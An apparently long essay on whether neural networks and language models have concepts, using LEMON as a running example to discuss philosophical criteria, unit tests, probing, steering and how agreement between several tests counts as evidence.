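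Recanati's reply succeeds, but it means that recognition can be required only for some of the concepts from which we build others. On his account, our shopper has PICKLED LEMON because she can combine PICKLED with LEMON, and her failure with the jar doesn't matter. Millikan could add that her own account never required recognising good instances in favourable conditions, and that anything we know about a thing can help us identify it. For example, someone can identify a pet fish, slowly and fallibly, by learning that an animal is a fish and then that a family keeps it for company. But she has to put these two judgements together, so her ability to recognise pet fish depends on her ability to combine concepts.

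Another of Fodor's arguments applies even to perfect recognition. A closed figure with straight sides has three sides if and only if it has three angles, so a system that sorted all possible shapes correctly might be using the concept TRIANGLE or TRILATERAL. Extra routes of recognition wouldn't show which, because they would all pick out the same shapes. Fodor concludes that sorting shows that a system has a concept only if the system uses that concept to sort, which presupposes what we wanted to explain. Someone who thinks concepts are shown by use could look for the difference in what the system does next, such as whether it needs an extra step to work out how many angles the figure has.

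Fodor doesn't think that having a concept requires drawing inferences either. He argues that if every inference we draw about lemons were part of having LEMON, hardly any two people would share the concept, since nearly everyone has some eccentric belief about lemons. If only some inferences counted, we would need a principle for choosing them, and he thinks nobody has found one. On his view, having LEMON is being able to think about lemons as such. Colin McGinn objects in *Fodor on Concept Possession* that this still makes a concept an ability. He argues that someone who thinks only about football is less able to think than a polymath but possesses his concepts just as fully. McGinn compares concepts to eyes and ears, which make abilities possible without being abilities.

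So Fodor supports only the negative half of the view. His positive account also gives researchers little to measure, since no probe or question directly detects thinking about lemons as such. They have to look for its consequences. The most promising is that anyone who has a concept can combine it with others, which Fodor's own argument relies on.

### The generality constraint

The philosopher Gareth Evans held that thought requires the ability to recombine concepts. Under his generality constraint, a thinker who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G. For example, someone who can think that this lemon is sour and that the roof is wet can also think that this lemon is wet. If she couldn't, we would have reason to doubt that her first thought had a separate part for the lemon, and it might instead have been a single response triggered by lemons.

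*Concept Empiricism, Content, and Compositionality* (Rice 2013) discusses a closely related idea, systematicity. Anyone who can think that Mary ate the fish can also think that the fish ate Mary. To explain this, a theory needs simple concepts to combine into complex ones, and it also needs having the complex thought to make its parts available for reuse, at least in most cases. Rice thinks that detectors have trouble meeting the demands on a theory of concepts. If Alice has met only Great Danes, the dog detector she forms from them probably won't respond to a Chihuahua. If her concept refers to whatever the detector reliably picks out, it isn't a concept of dogs. Millikan would agree that the detector doesn't fix the reference, but she would appeal to its history and function instead.

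A thinker may not need language to recombine concepts. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, recounts Elisabeth Camp's example of a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog always as a threat. We can explain this behaviour by supposing that the dog represents individuals separately from the roles they play. Camp adds that concepts must be usable when their objects are absent. Boge also discusses Newen and Bartels, who base their account on Alex, a parrot that could say whether two objects, even unfamiliar ones, matched in colour or in shape. They hold that to have a concept of one colour, a thinker must also have concepts of a contrasting colour and of two contrasting properties of another kind, such as two shapes.

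A language model will write "this lemon is wet" on request, but this is weak evidence that it passes Evans's test, because a program can do the same by putting any noun into a slot. Better evidence would be that the model's predictions change with the new combination, so that it predicts that a glass lemon will shatter when dropped and that a frozen one will be hard to squeeze. Even then, the answers wouldn't show whether a separate, reusable part of the model's internal state was responsible for them.

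### Unit tests for concepts

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, looked for such parts inside image networks. They began with five conditions from Fodor's 1998 book: concepts act as causes and effects in the mind, apply to things in the world, are constituents of thoughts and of one another, are in many cases learned, and are shared between people. They left out the condition about learning because they considered it uncontroversial, and turned the other four into unit tests, named after the small checks that programmers run on parts of a program. They consider passing the tests necessary but not sufficient for having concepts. None of the tests covers, for example, combinations in which order matters, as in "John loves Mary".

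The researchers generated pictures of 18 kinds, with 1,000 training examples of each. Every kind had an invented name and combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two edge types (clean or fuzzy). A "dax", for example, consisted of clean-edged ovals in a horizontal layout, so DAX was a complex concept with three known parts.

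The researchers tested five networks. One had learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs, and two were the image encoders of CLIP models, which learn from captioned pictures. The other two started from random weights and learned only from the synthetic pictures. For each network, one linear classifier predicted the picture's name from the final activations, and others predicted its layout, shape and edge. To remove a part such as layout, the researchers found the direction that best separated the different layouts and removed the activations' variation along it.

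| Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded: the name depends on the right visual features | Change one feature of a picture and check the name | Met, with about 98% correct |
| Reusable: a part is the same whatever accompanies it | Train a detector for the part on some kinds of picture and test it on others | Mostly met, with about 75% correct in the harder version |
| Modular: one part can go while the others stay | Remove a part, then check for all three | Largely met |
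| Causal: the parts produce the name | Remove a part, then check the name | Failed by all five networks |

The result for grounding depended on the training data. When the researchers gave each kind its own colour in 99% of the training pictures and then removed that correlation, the three pretrained networks still named about 75% of pictures correctly, compared with 5.6% by guessing. In the harder version of the reusability test, the researchers trained the detector for "horizontal" only on daxes, so it could easily have learned something about horizontal ovals that didn't apply to horizontal rectangles.

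Lovering and Pavlick also gave the naming task to 150 people, who saw three examples of each kind. The majority's answer was right only 63% of the time, largely because clean and fuzzy edges were hard to tell apart. The researchers don't conclude that people lacked the concepts. Someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk may still have the concept CAT. By the same reasoning, the networks' sharper discrimination doesn't give them a better claim to having the concept DAX.

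In the causal test, the researchers removed layout to see whether the parts affect naming. The naming classifier should then have confused daxes with "slups", which differ from them only in layout, but it still got the layout right far more often than the one time in three expected by chance. Removing further directions made the classifier worse at everything, including shape and edge.

They suggest that a network might hold a separate symbol for the whole dax alongside its parts, and that the name depends on the whole. Fodor's condition might still hold if the parts gave rise to the whole in an earlier layer. The parts became detectable in earlier layers than the whole, and the overall error rates were roughly as expected, which gives this some support. But if a network calls a dax a "blick" because it has mistaken ovals for rectangles, the classifier for shape should make the same mistake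 on the same picture. In most of the networks, the two kinds of classifier made different mistakes until the final layer. This is also inconclusive, because when a network can't yet tell ovals from rectangles, both classifiers may be guessing, and their guesses needn't match.

A network can fail this causal test and still use the information. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), explains that later stages may read information differently from the researcher's classifier. A fair test has to make the information unreadable to any part of the network that might plausibly use it, and leave everything else intact. Lovering and Pavlick's first step hid layout from the layout classifier, but the naming classifier could evidently still read it. Their further steps damaged the other information. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the parts play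 no causal role, and Lovering and Pavlick say that better methods of removal might change the result.

They describe their aim as converging evidence, but here several investigators' methods converge on one theory of concepts. Every input was a picture, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of these networks could identify a dax from a description, and it doesn't bear on whether different routes of recognition lead to the same concept.

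Later experiments on other networks found the causal link that was missing in 2022. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points to Othello-GPT, whose predicted moves changed when researchers edited its internal record of the board. A board consists of squares somewhat as a dax consists of its layout, shape and edge, so this comes close to passing the causal test. But the record doesn't always affect the move. Late in a game, the network often computes its move before the board, probably because almost every empty square is legal by then. Yetman also describes an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, which normally named physics as the most interesting science but named neuroscience when researchers increased the activation of a feature for brain sciences. These results undermine any general claim that the internal parts of neural networks don't affect their output, but they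 don't show that the five image networks name a dax by way of its parts.

### Testing a lemon state

Suppose a researcher suspects that a state in a language model represents lemons. Harding offers three criteria for representation, which she presents as building blocks that many philosophers accept, not as a definition. The state must carry information about lemons, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent.

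Harding measures information as

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about whether an input involves lemons and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations h. If half the inputs involve lemons, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's average error, measured in bits by the standard training loss, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. So if a probe achieves an average loss of 0.2 on new inputs, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about lemons.

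To test use, the researcher removes the information about the concept, leaves the rest alone and checks whether the model gets worse in the expected way. If a story mentions a lemon and the model has to say how the fruit tastes, it should become unsure between sour and sweet. If it starts to make grammatical mistakes instead, she has probably damaged something else. To test for misrepresentation, she needs a case in which the model makes a mistake. Suppose it reads about a wax lemon and predicts that juice will run out when someone cuts it. She changes the model's internal state so that it no longer indicates a lemon. If the prediction improves, the state had misrepresented the wax fruit. This test distinguishes a model that wrongly represents something as a lemon from one that has no representation of lemons.

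Yetman proposes that a model's state represents lemons if it carries information about lemons, the model can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour towards lemons, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A tourist can use a map of Toronto to find a station or to mop up spilled milk, but she exploits the map's information about the streets only when she uses it to find the station. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in the circumstances.

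Harding ties representation to a particular task, whereas Yetman wants it to explain behaviour across many, since a map that helped with only one journey would hardly be a map of the city. For LEMON, the same state should help explain what the model does when it describes a fruit bowl, suggests a substitute for vinegar and warns a cook with a cut finger. This brings Yetman's conditions closer to the idea that concepts are for use. Yetman doesn't require misrepresentation, because misrepresentation doesn't always lead to failure. A driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that gets only the highways right. Harding's test is still a good way to find out when misrepresentation does lead to failure.

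Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers cases where the relations among a model's states, and not just a single state, might represent something. For example, the model's activations for "lemon", "lime" and "orange" might lie closer together the more alike the fruits taste. Williams warns that such correspondences are easy to find, because almost any structure matches some other structure in some respect. The match with taste might also be a by-product of a match with text, since writers use the names of similar fruits in similar sentences. The correspondence grounds a representation of the fruits themselves only if the model exploits it in a way that explains the model's success at some task. In the rat's brain, for example, cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and several models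 of route planning suggest that the rat uses this joint activity to find a short way to its goal.

Yetman describes an experiment that suggests a language model can use relations of this kind. Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model 60 examples pairing numerical colour codes with colour names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the whole scheme, giving each code a new name but preserving the relations among the colours, the figure was 36%. When they shuffled the pairs at random, it was 13%. The model could hardly have memorised the rotated pairs, but it may still have been using relations among words. Williams treats this as the main difficulty for models that deal only in text, because their tasks also seem to concern text. Williams nevertheless argues that it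 is a serious possibility that these models represent the world, and that further evidence could support this.

A lemon state that passed all these tests would represent lemons, or at least a feature of text that goes with them. Yetman explicitly leaves open whether such representations are concepts. None of the tests checks whether the model can separate the lemon state from what usually accompanies it and combine it with GLASS or FROZEN, as the generality constraint requires.

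### Functional concept proxies

Boge defines a functional concept proxy as something that stands in for a concept on a particular set of tasks without being a concept itself. It plays the same causal roles on every task in the set as the stable, revisable mental representation that we would posit to explain a person's success, but it doesn't do so on at least one task outside the set. For example, a network might have a proxy for LEMON that works for naming fruit in photographs but fails when the question is what happens to the fruit in an oven.

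This notion is permissive enough that Boge thinks even an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for PERSON, though only because its designers put it there. Deep neural networks are special because they develop proxies on their own, including some for features that people have no concept of. A network may then succeed at a scientific task for reasons that no scientist understands.

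Boge has two reasons for not calling these proxies concepts. The first is that consciousness may be necessary for some of what concepts do, such as helping us draw conclusions from an imagined triangle, and there is little evidence that present networks are conscious. The second, on which he relies more, is that people can keep enriching a concept by connecting it with others. A student may begin a course on epigenetics knowing only that the word sounds like "genetics", and end it able to connect the concept with diabetes and antibiotics. Boge doubts that a network trained to minimise one fixed measure of error acquires such flexible connections. He tests for them by changing a task slightly and seeing what mistakes the network makes.

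People who have a concept also make mistakes on altered tasks, so a failure suggests a proxy only if someone with the concept would normally succeed. Lovering and Pavlick's results with volunteers show how easily trouble seeing fuzzy edges could be mistaken for a missing concept. Models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it raise a similar problem. Boge expected that the claim that networks have concepts would be much easier to defend if they took several kinds of input, such as images together with text. Such models are now common, so the doubts he based on earlier systems need testing again.

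### Which attributes, and what they explain

One model may have the concept LEMON if that requires free recombination, but perhaps no model has it if consciousness is also required. Nicholas Shea thinks we needn't settle on one definition of "concept". In the *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Sarah Fisher pointed out that language models lack many of the special systems people use to simulate situations, such as a mental map of space. She asked, in effect, whether this disqualifies them from having concepts. Shea replies that "concept" is a theoretical term with more and less demanding definitions, so we should say which attributes we mean and what they explain.

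Shea follows this advice with human concepts. He starts with examples, the elements that people seem to recombine freely when they deliberate, and then investigates what they are like. These elements might turn out not to recombine freely, because people's flexible thinking could depend on some clever arrangement of more specialised systems. He says that we would then correct our theory of concepts but still be talking about the same things. On this approach, the generality constraint would be a hypothesis about human thought, and a network that violated it wouldn't automatically lack concepts.

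Shea can also describe a deep difference between people and current chatbots without denying that chatbots have concepts. On his account, people combine general-purpose concepts with specialised simulations, which helps them work out which of the many facts they know matter to a problem. He thinks chatbots don't yet do this, though he allows that a model that has learned how colours resemble each other may already have one of the specialised systems.

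A researcher could report that a model combines its lemon state with states for materials it has never encountered in a fruit, which would explain its correct answers about glass lemons. If she found evidence of a simulation, she could report separately that the model can imagine squeezing one, and say which further answers that explains.

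## When agreement between routes counts as evidence

Every test described so far can give the wrong answer. A probe for lemons may detect only yellowness, and a model that names lemons in photographs may not recognize the French word *citron*. A researcher might therefore run several tests and see whether they agree. Millikan treats such agreement as evidence of something real, even for someone with no theory of how the tests work. The evidence is stronger the less likely the tests would be to agree if the model lacked the concept.

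Suppose having LEMON means being able to keep track of lemons. A researcher tests a model through three routes: the word, a photograph and a description. Before she starts, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has the concept. A model with the concept would pass each test with probability 0.9, and a model without it would pass with probability 0.1. A single pass is therefore nine times as probable with the concept as without it. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio.

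If the three results are independent, their ratios multiply, so three passes give 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 729 gives odds of 81 to 1 that the network has the concept, a probability of about 99%.

That is strong evidence, but requiring three passes would be a poor way to define having the concept. A model with the concept passes all three tests with probability 0.9³, or about 73%, so the requirement would wrongly reject about 27% of the models that have it. It would also provide no sensible way to judge a model that passed two tests and failed one, which has a likelihood ratio of 9 × 9 × 1/9 = 9 and a 50% probability of having the concept.

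### Shared shortcuts

The figure of 99% assumes that a model without the concept could pass all three tests only by three separate accidents. But the model might track citrus fruit in general, and the tests might include no other citrus fruit. It would then pass through every route for the same reason. A cue of this kind is a shared shortcut. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model without LEMON has one, and that the shortcut makes it pass every time. The probability of three passes without the concept is now

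0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.051,

where it used to be 0.001. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.729 ÷ 0.051, or about 14, and the probability that the model has the concept falls to about 61%.

Adding more routes doesn't repair this. For *n* routes that all pass, the ratio is

0.9ⁿ ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ).

The ratio's numerator can't exceed 1 and its denominator is always more than 0.05, so the ratio stays below 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 however many routes there are. Even a ratio of 20 would raise the probability only to 69%.

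| Routes, all passed | Ratio if independent | Probability of LEMON | Ratio with a 5% shortcut | Probability of LEMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 50% | 6.2 | 41% |
| 2 | 81 | 90% | 13.6 | 60% |
| 3 | 729 | 99% | 14.3 | 61% |
| 4 | 6,561 | 99.9% | 13.1 | 59% |
| 10 | about 3.5 billion | nearly 100% | 7.0 | 44% |

When the shortcut is possible, the evidence gets weaker after the third route. A model with the concept fails one test in ten and a model with the shortcut never fails, so a long perfect record begins to favor the shortcut. A real shortcut would presumably fail sometimes too, which would reduce this effect. The ceiling also depends on the shortcut's 5% probability, which is invented. At 1%, the ceiling would be 100, and three passes would make the concept about 88% likely.

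A different kind of test gives much stronger evidence. Suppose the researcher adds a test in which the model must tell lemons from limes. A model with LEMON passes with probability 0.9, and any other model, including one that tracks citrus fruit, passes with probability 0.1. If the model passes this test as well as the first three, the ratio rises to about 129 and the probability that it has LEMON rises to 93%.

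### Independence inside one network

The figure of 729 assumes that the routes are independent once we know whether the model has the concept. Among models without LEMON, for example, passing by photograph should make passing by word no more likely. If we don't know whether a model has LEMON, a pass on the photograph should still make us more confident that it will pass on the word, because both may come from the same ability.

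A network trained on one body of data will often violate this condition. People write captions to fit photographs, translators write French sentences to fit English ones, and descriptions of lemons often appear near the word "lemon", so the statistics of one route carry over into the others. If photographs of lemons often show them beside fish, the captions will mention fish, and so may the recipes in both languages. A model that tracked "fruit that people serve with fish" could then pass a test of recognition by every route.

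Pixels, English and French are different things. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call this ontic independence, which holds when lines of evidence depend on different materials, assumptions or theories. They argue that it doesn't guarantee probabilistic independence and that arguments from agreement need more than ontic independence, and the fish example supports them.

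A tester can reduce the dependence by separating cues that usually occur together. She could show the model a lemon on a workbench, a lime beside a fish, an unripe green lemon and a lemon-shaped bar of soap. She could also write descriptions that mention neither fish nor yellow.

She could estimate how much dependence remains by checking whether the model makes the same mistakes on each route. Suppose she has a photograph and two written descriptions of each of 1,000 limes, and the model mistakes a tenth of the limes for lemons on each route. If the errors were independent, it would get only about one lime wrong on all three routes. If it got 50 wrong on all three, the routes would probably share a cause of error. This test measures mistakes about individual fruits, whereas the 5% in the example was a probability about whole models, so the test can warn her of dependence but can't give her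 the figure for models.

To estimate the number, she could train a hundred small models on data with all lemons removed and count how many still passed every test. Doing this with large models would take a lot of compute, and small models might rely on different shortcuts than large ones. But without an estimate like this, a researcher who reports that three routes agree can't tell whether the strength of her evidence is closer to 729 or to 14.

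### The robustness debate

Philosophers of science call a result robust when scientists reach it by several different means. Their standard example is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of any substance. In 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin used the agreement between thirteen ways of measuring this number to argue that molecules are real. *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (Stegenga, 2009) lists experiments on the jiggling of suspended particles, radioactive decay, X-rays, the radiation from hot bodies and electrochemistry among the methods that philosophers cite. It would be very strange for these methods to give the same number if there were no molecules.

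Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, gives a general reason for relying on agreement. An argument that depends on ten steps, each with a 1% chance of error, fails about 10% of the time. If three arguments for the same conclusion each have a 10% chance of failing, and their failures are independent, all three fail only one time in a thousand. So someone who makes mistakes does better with several short, fallible arguments than with one long one. Wimsatt also applies this to measurement, where several imperfect operations together describe a quantity better than any one alone.

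His one in a thousand equals the chance of three accidental passes in the LEMON example. It isn't the chance that the conclusion is wrong, which also depends on how plausible the conclusion was beforehand. If only one model in a thousand had LEMON, a model with three independent passes would have about a 42% chance of having it.

Wimsatt describes a failure of robustness in biology. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models of group selection, the process by which some groups of organisms outlast or outbreed others, and nearly all the models implied that it hardly ever matters in evolution. Michael Wade then found in laboratory experiments with flour beetles that group selection could overpower selection among individuals, even when the two favored opposite outcomes. He then found five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which counted against group selection. Every model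 made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Some of the modelers were sympathetic to group selection, so a wish to dismiss it doesn't explain the agreement. Wimsatt attributes the agreement to the modelers' shared habits of simplification.

Stegenga also argues that scientists often lack a second method, and that when they invent one they may calibrate it against the first, which makes the two agree. Agreement can mislead too. Several ways of preparing bacteria for the electron microscope showed a bag-like structure, the mesosome, which biologists now regard as an artefact of the preparation. Other writers count the same history as a success for robustness, because the mesosome did not appear under other preparations. Both accounts can be right if some of the preparations shared a fault that the others lacked.

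Stegenga thinks the hard problem is that different methods usually disagree. His example is how influenza spreads. Doctors and nurses rarely caught it from patients unless they had cared for them closely, which suggested that it spreads by contact. Mathematical models, and a case in which one passenger infected many others on a grounded aeroplane, suggested that it travels through the air. Animal studies were mixed. There was no accepted way to weigh a clinician's experience against a model of sneezes. Stegenga concludes that robustness is "worse than useless" in such cases, because the variety of methods created the problem.

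The LEMON example seems to avoid this only because the pass rates were given, which made it possible to assign a probability of exactly 50% to two passes and a failure. A researcher with a real model doesn't know how often a model with LEMON would fail on descriptions, or how to compare a probe's accuracy with the size of a steering effect.

Stegenga's critics reply that disagreement can still guide research. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) draws on clinical research to answer his claim that robustness is useless when results conflict. In *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, Kuorikoski and Marchionni argue that using multiple methods is valuable because it helps control for the likely errors of each one. If a model passes on photographs and fails on descriptions, the researcher can ask which error would produce that pattern, and look for it. For example, the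 descriptions may have been too vague for a person to identify a lemon either. This seems right as advice about what to do next, but it doesn't tell the researcher how confident to be in the meantime, which was Stegenga's complaint.

### Ruling out rivals

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach argues that the debate has relied too heavily on independence. He uses the example of the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Brown first suspected that the cause was peculiar to the plant he was studying, *Clarkia pulchella*, but the pollen of other plants moved too. To test whether the cause was a vital force in living matter, he tried powdered minerals, and they also moved. Physicists later traced the motion to the molecules of the liquid.

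Brown's experiments were far from independent. They shared a medium and much of their set-up, and if the lighting had caused one result, it would probably have caused the others. Yet each new experiment clearly helped. Schupbach argues that this is because each one ruled out a rival explanation. A new method adds support to a hypothesis when the hypothesis would explain getting the same result again, but a remaining rival would lead us to expect a different one. The methods may otherwise be very similar.

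This is why the lime test added much more evidence than another ordinary route would have. The main remaining rival explanation was that the model tracked citrus fruit in general, and such a model could pass all the ordinary routes. Similarly, success with the French *citron* after success with "lemon" rules out a response to English spelling. Success with the Spanish *limón* may then add very little, because few rival explanations predict success in French and failure in Spanish. A green lemon would be a more informative test, because a model that relies on yellowness could fail it.

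*Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) questions how well Schupbach's account extends to agreement among theoretical models, although tests on a neural network are closer to Brown's experiments. A more serious limit for LEMON is that a researcher can eliminate only the rival explanations she has thought of. If the network tracks a mixture of texture and context that people have no word for, she may never design the test that would expose it.

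### LEMON and LIME in one matrix

Psychologists met a version of this problem in personality tests. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) reprinted data from a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another. Their ratings for courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74, but the courtesy ratings had a correlation of only 0.13 with a word-association test for courtesy. The ratings apparently had more to do with how children rate each other in general than with courtesy.

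Campbell and Fiske concluded that researchers should measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. With a single method, they argued, nobody can tell how much of a score comes from the trait and how much from the method. Scores for the same trait should correlate across methods, which is convergent validity. Scores for different traits should not correlate too highly, even when they come from the same method, which is discriminant validity. They presented this approach as a departure from Bridgman's rule of one operation per concept.

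Suppose a researcher collects several hundred passages in which lemons and limes occur independently. She scores each passage for both fruits with a pair of probes, then asks the model to rate how much the passage is about each fruit. The correlations might be as follows, where the diagonal shows how well each measure agrees with itself when repeated.

| | Probe: LEMON | Probe: LIME | Question: LEMON | Question: LIME |
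|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: LEMON | 0.90 | | | |
| Probe: LIME | 0.70 | 0.88 | | |
| Question: LEMON | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.85 | |
| Question: LIME | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

The probe and the question agree moderately about lemons (0.55) and limes (0.50). These correlations are well above those between different fruits measured in different ways (0.25 and 0.22), so there is some convergence. But the lemon probe agrees better with the lime probe (0.70) than with the model's own answers about lemons. A likely reason is that both probes respond to citrus fruit, which a researcher who measured only lemons would have missed. The questions separate the fruits better, with a correlation of 0.35 between the answers about lemons and those about limes.

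Campbell and Fiske add that the relations between traits should follow the same pattern whichever method measures them. The researcher would need a third concept to check this. For instance, LEMON should be closer to LIME than to PLUM under both methods.

The matrix doesn't require the methods to be fully independent. A fault they share tends to raise the correlations between different fruits as well as those for the same fruit, so the researcher can look at the gap between the two kinds of correlation. However, LIME exposes only the shortcuts that lemons and limes have in common. If both methods relied on the nearby mention of fish, and fish rarely accompanied limes, the matrix would still look excellent.

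*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes such a matrix for language models, with direct prompts, paraphrases and prompts in other languages as the methods. In one example, a model interprets an idiom correctly when asked in English but not in Bengali. The paper calls this a lack of discriminant validity, but in Campbell and Fiske's terms it is a failure of convergence.

The matrix has already cast doubt on what AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, measure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see which ones ranked the models alike. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (0.275 against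 0.138). When the researchers grouped formats only by whether an AI judge did the scoring, the effect of a shared concept disappeared.

One benchmark for social bias asks who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may say "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on this benchmark correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. They caution that they didn't remove the effect of general ability, which could make benchmarks for different skills agree. Their results still show that agreement can easily come from the form of a test.

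### Do methods that detect a concept also steer it?

Probing and steering seem a promising pair for the matrix because probing reads a model's state and steering changes it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared many techniques on both tasks, using 500 concepts and two of Google's Gemma 2 models. For each concept, another language model wrote passages that contained it. The evaluation also included hard negatives, which are passages that use a related word in a different sense, such as "lemon" for a faulty car.

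The detection score is the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, an AI judge rated whether the altered model's answers expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The combined score runs from 0 to 2 and is low if any of the three ratings is low.

| Technique | Detection | Steering |
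|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The probe and the difference between averages detect concepts equally well, but the difference between averages steers more than twice as well. Using labelled examples to choose the autoencoder's feature greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. Wu and colleagues conclude that better classification doesn't lead directly to better steering. ReFT-r1 does fairly well at both, but it was trained to do both, so its success isn't a case of two methods independently finding the same direction.

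The bag-of-words classifier scores 0.914 using only the word counts of each passage, without any information from inside the Gemma models. Vocabulary alone is therefore enough to achieve most of the probe's performance. This may be partly because the passages had different writers, since the positive examples came from one language model and the ordinary negative ones from the Gemma model under study. A probe and an autoencoder feature that both score above 0.9 here may agree because both rely on telltale words.

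Later work disputes some of these rankings. *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* (2026) reverses the subtitle of *AxBench*. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) had an AI agent write 25 sentences in closely matched pairs for each of ten *AxBench* concepts, and computed a direction from the difference in average activations. In this comparison the better detector also steered better, and its lead in detection was largest on the hard negatives. Closely matched examples leave fewer surface cues to exploit, so it makes sense that using them would bring detection and steering results into closer agreement. But the sample is small, covering ten concepts in one layer of one model.

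*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), which studied whether models can tell real people and things from invented ones, gives the clearest example of detection and control disagreeing. From the fifth layer on, a single direction separated the two groups perfectly. Pushing the model along that direction barely changed its behaviour, and the small effect it had was to increase fabrication. A second direction made the model decline to answer but detected invented names poorly. The two directions were roughly 80 degrees apart in all four models. The study attributes the first direction's failure to control behaviour to a mechanism that copies the name in the question into the answer and overwhelms the signal that the name is unfamiliar. Turning the first direction 15 degrees towards the second raised one measure of refusal from 13% to 60%.

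A failure to steer therefore doesn't show that the detector found nothing. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examined 24 families of concepts and found that steering works when a concept's direction lines up with those the model uses to choose its next word. The directions for continents lined up well, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 in one Llama model. The direction for whether a number is odd or even lined up poorly, and steering did almost nothing. Some concepts may be present in a form that adding a single direction can't exploit. Kuorikoski and Marchionni's approach would have researchers look for this kind of explanation, which traces the disagreement to a known limitation of one method.

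Successful steering can also mislead if researchers measure success with the detector they steered by. In *RAPTOR* (2026), the researchers added a probe's own direction to the activations and raised the strength until the probe was almost certain that the concept was present. As one would expect, this gave them nearly perfect control over the probe's reading. The researchers recognised that this doesn't guarantee good text, so they used a separate judge to assess the text. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (2026) used a somewhat more demanding check, in which the unsteered model reread the steered text. The text moved in the intended direction for 48 of 53 concepts in one model and 36 in a smaller one. But this check still relied on the steering vector, and in the smaller model the text hardly ever named the steered concept.

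Few of these comparisons test whether steering towards one concept also affects its neighbours. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) tested this in a type of model that sends each word through a few of many specialised subnetworks. It steered the model by changing which subnetworks were used, then counted the words associated with every concept under study, including those it hadn't steered towards. Steering towards religion or money had a strong effect, and mainly increased words associated with the chosen concept. Steering towards law had a weak effect, and steering towards six other concepts, including food, didn't work reliably. To test a direction for LEMON, a researcher could steer with it and count mentions of both lemons and limes. If both rose equally, she would have reason to suspect that the direction represented citrus fruit, even if her probe had found every lemon.

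## Whether different routes meet inside neural networks

A model may correctly name a lemon from a photograph, a description and the French word *citron*, but we can't tell from its answers how it connects these inputs. The routes may meet, so that all three inputs produce the same internal state, which later stages of the network then use. They may instead stay separate until the output, with one part of the network turning photographs of lemons into the word "lemon" and another turning *citron* into "lemon". Or the model may keep a separate state for each route but pass information between them.

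Suppose a model reads in French that the price of *citrons* (lemons) has doubled, and then has to estimate in English what it costs to make lemonade. If its French and English routes join only at the output, it will give the old cost. If the routes meet in one shared state, or if information passes between separate states, it can give the new cost. Since both of these arrangements can produce the new cost, researchers have to examine the model's internals to tell them apart.

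### Shared features in CLIP and Claude 3 Sonnet

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) describes a unit in CLIP, OpenAI's vision system that learns from captioned pictures. The unit, in the second-to-last layer of one CLIP network, responds to photographs of Spider-Man and of spiders, to comic-book drawings, and to the text "spider". OpenAI compared such "multimodal neurons" to a cell in the human brain that responds to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to sketches of her and to her written name. A unit for people in an older image classifier responded to faces but not significantly to drawings of them.

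All of these inputs reached CLIP as pixels, including the word, which was a picture of writing. The unit also responds to both real spiders and the superhero, so it is unclear which of them it tracks, if either. And the link between words and things causes errors. CLIP can mistake a labeled object for the thing named on the label, so it might classify a lemon with a paper "lime" label as a lime.

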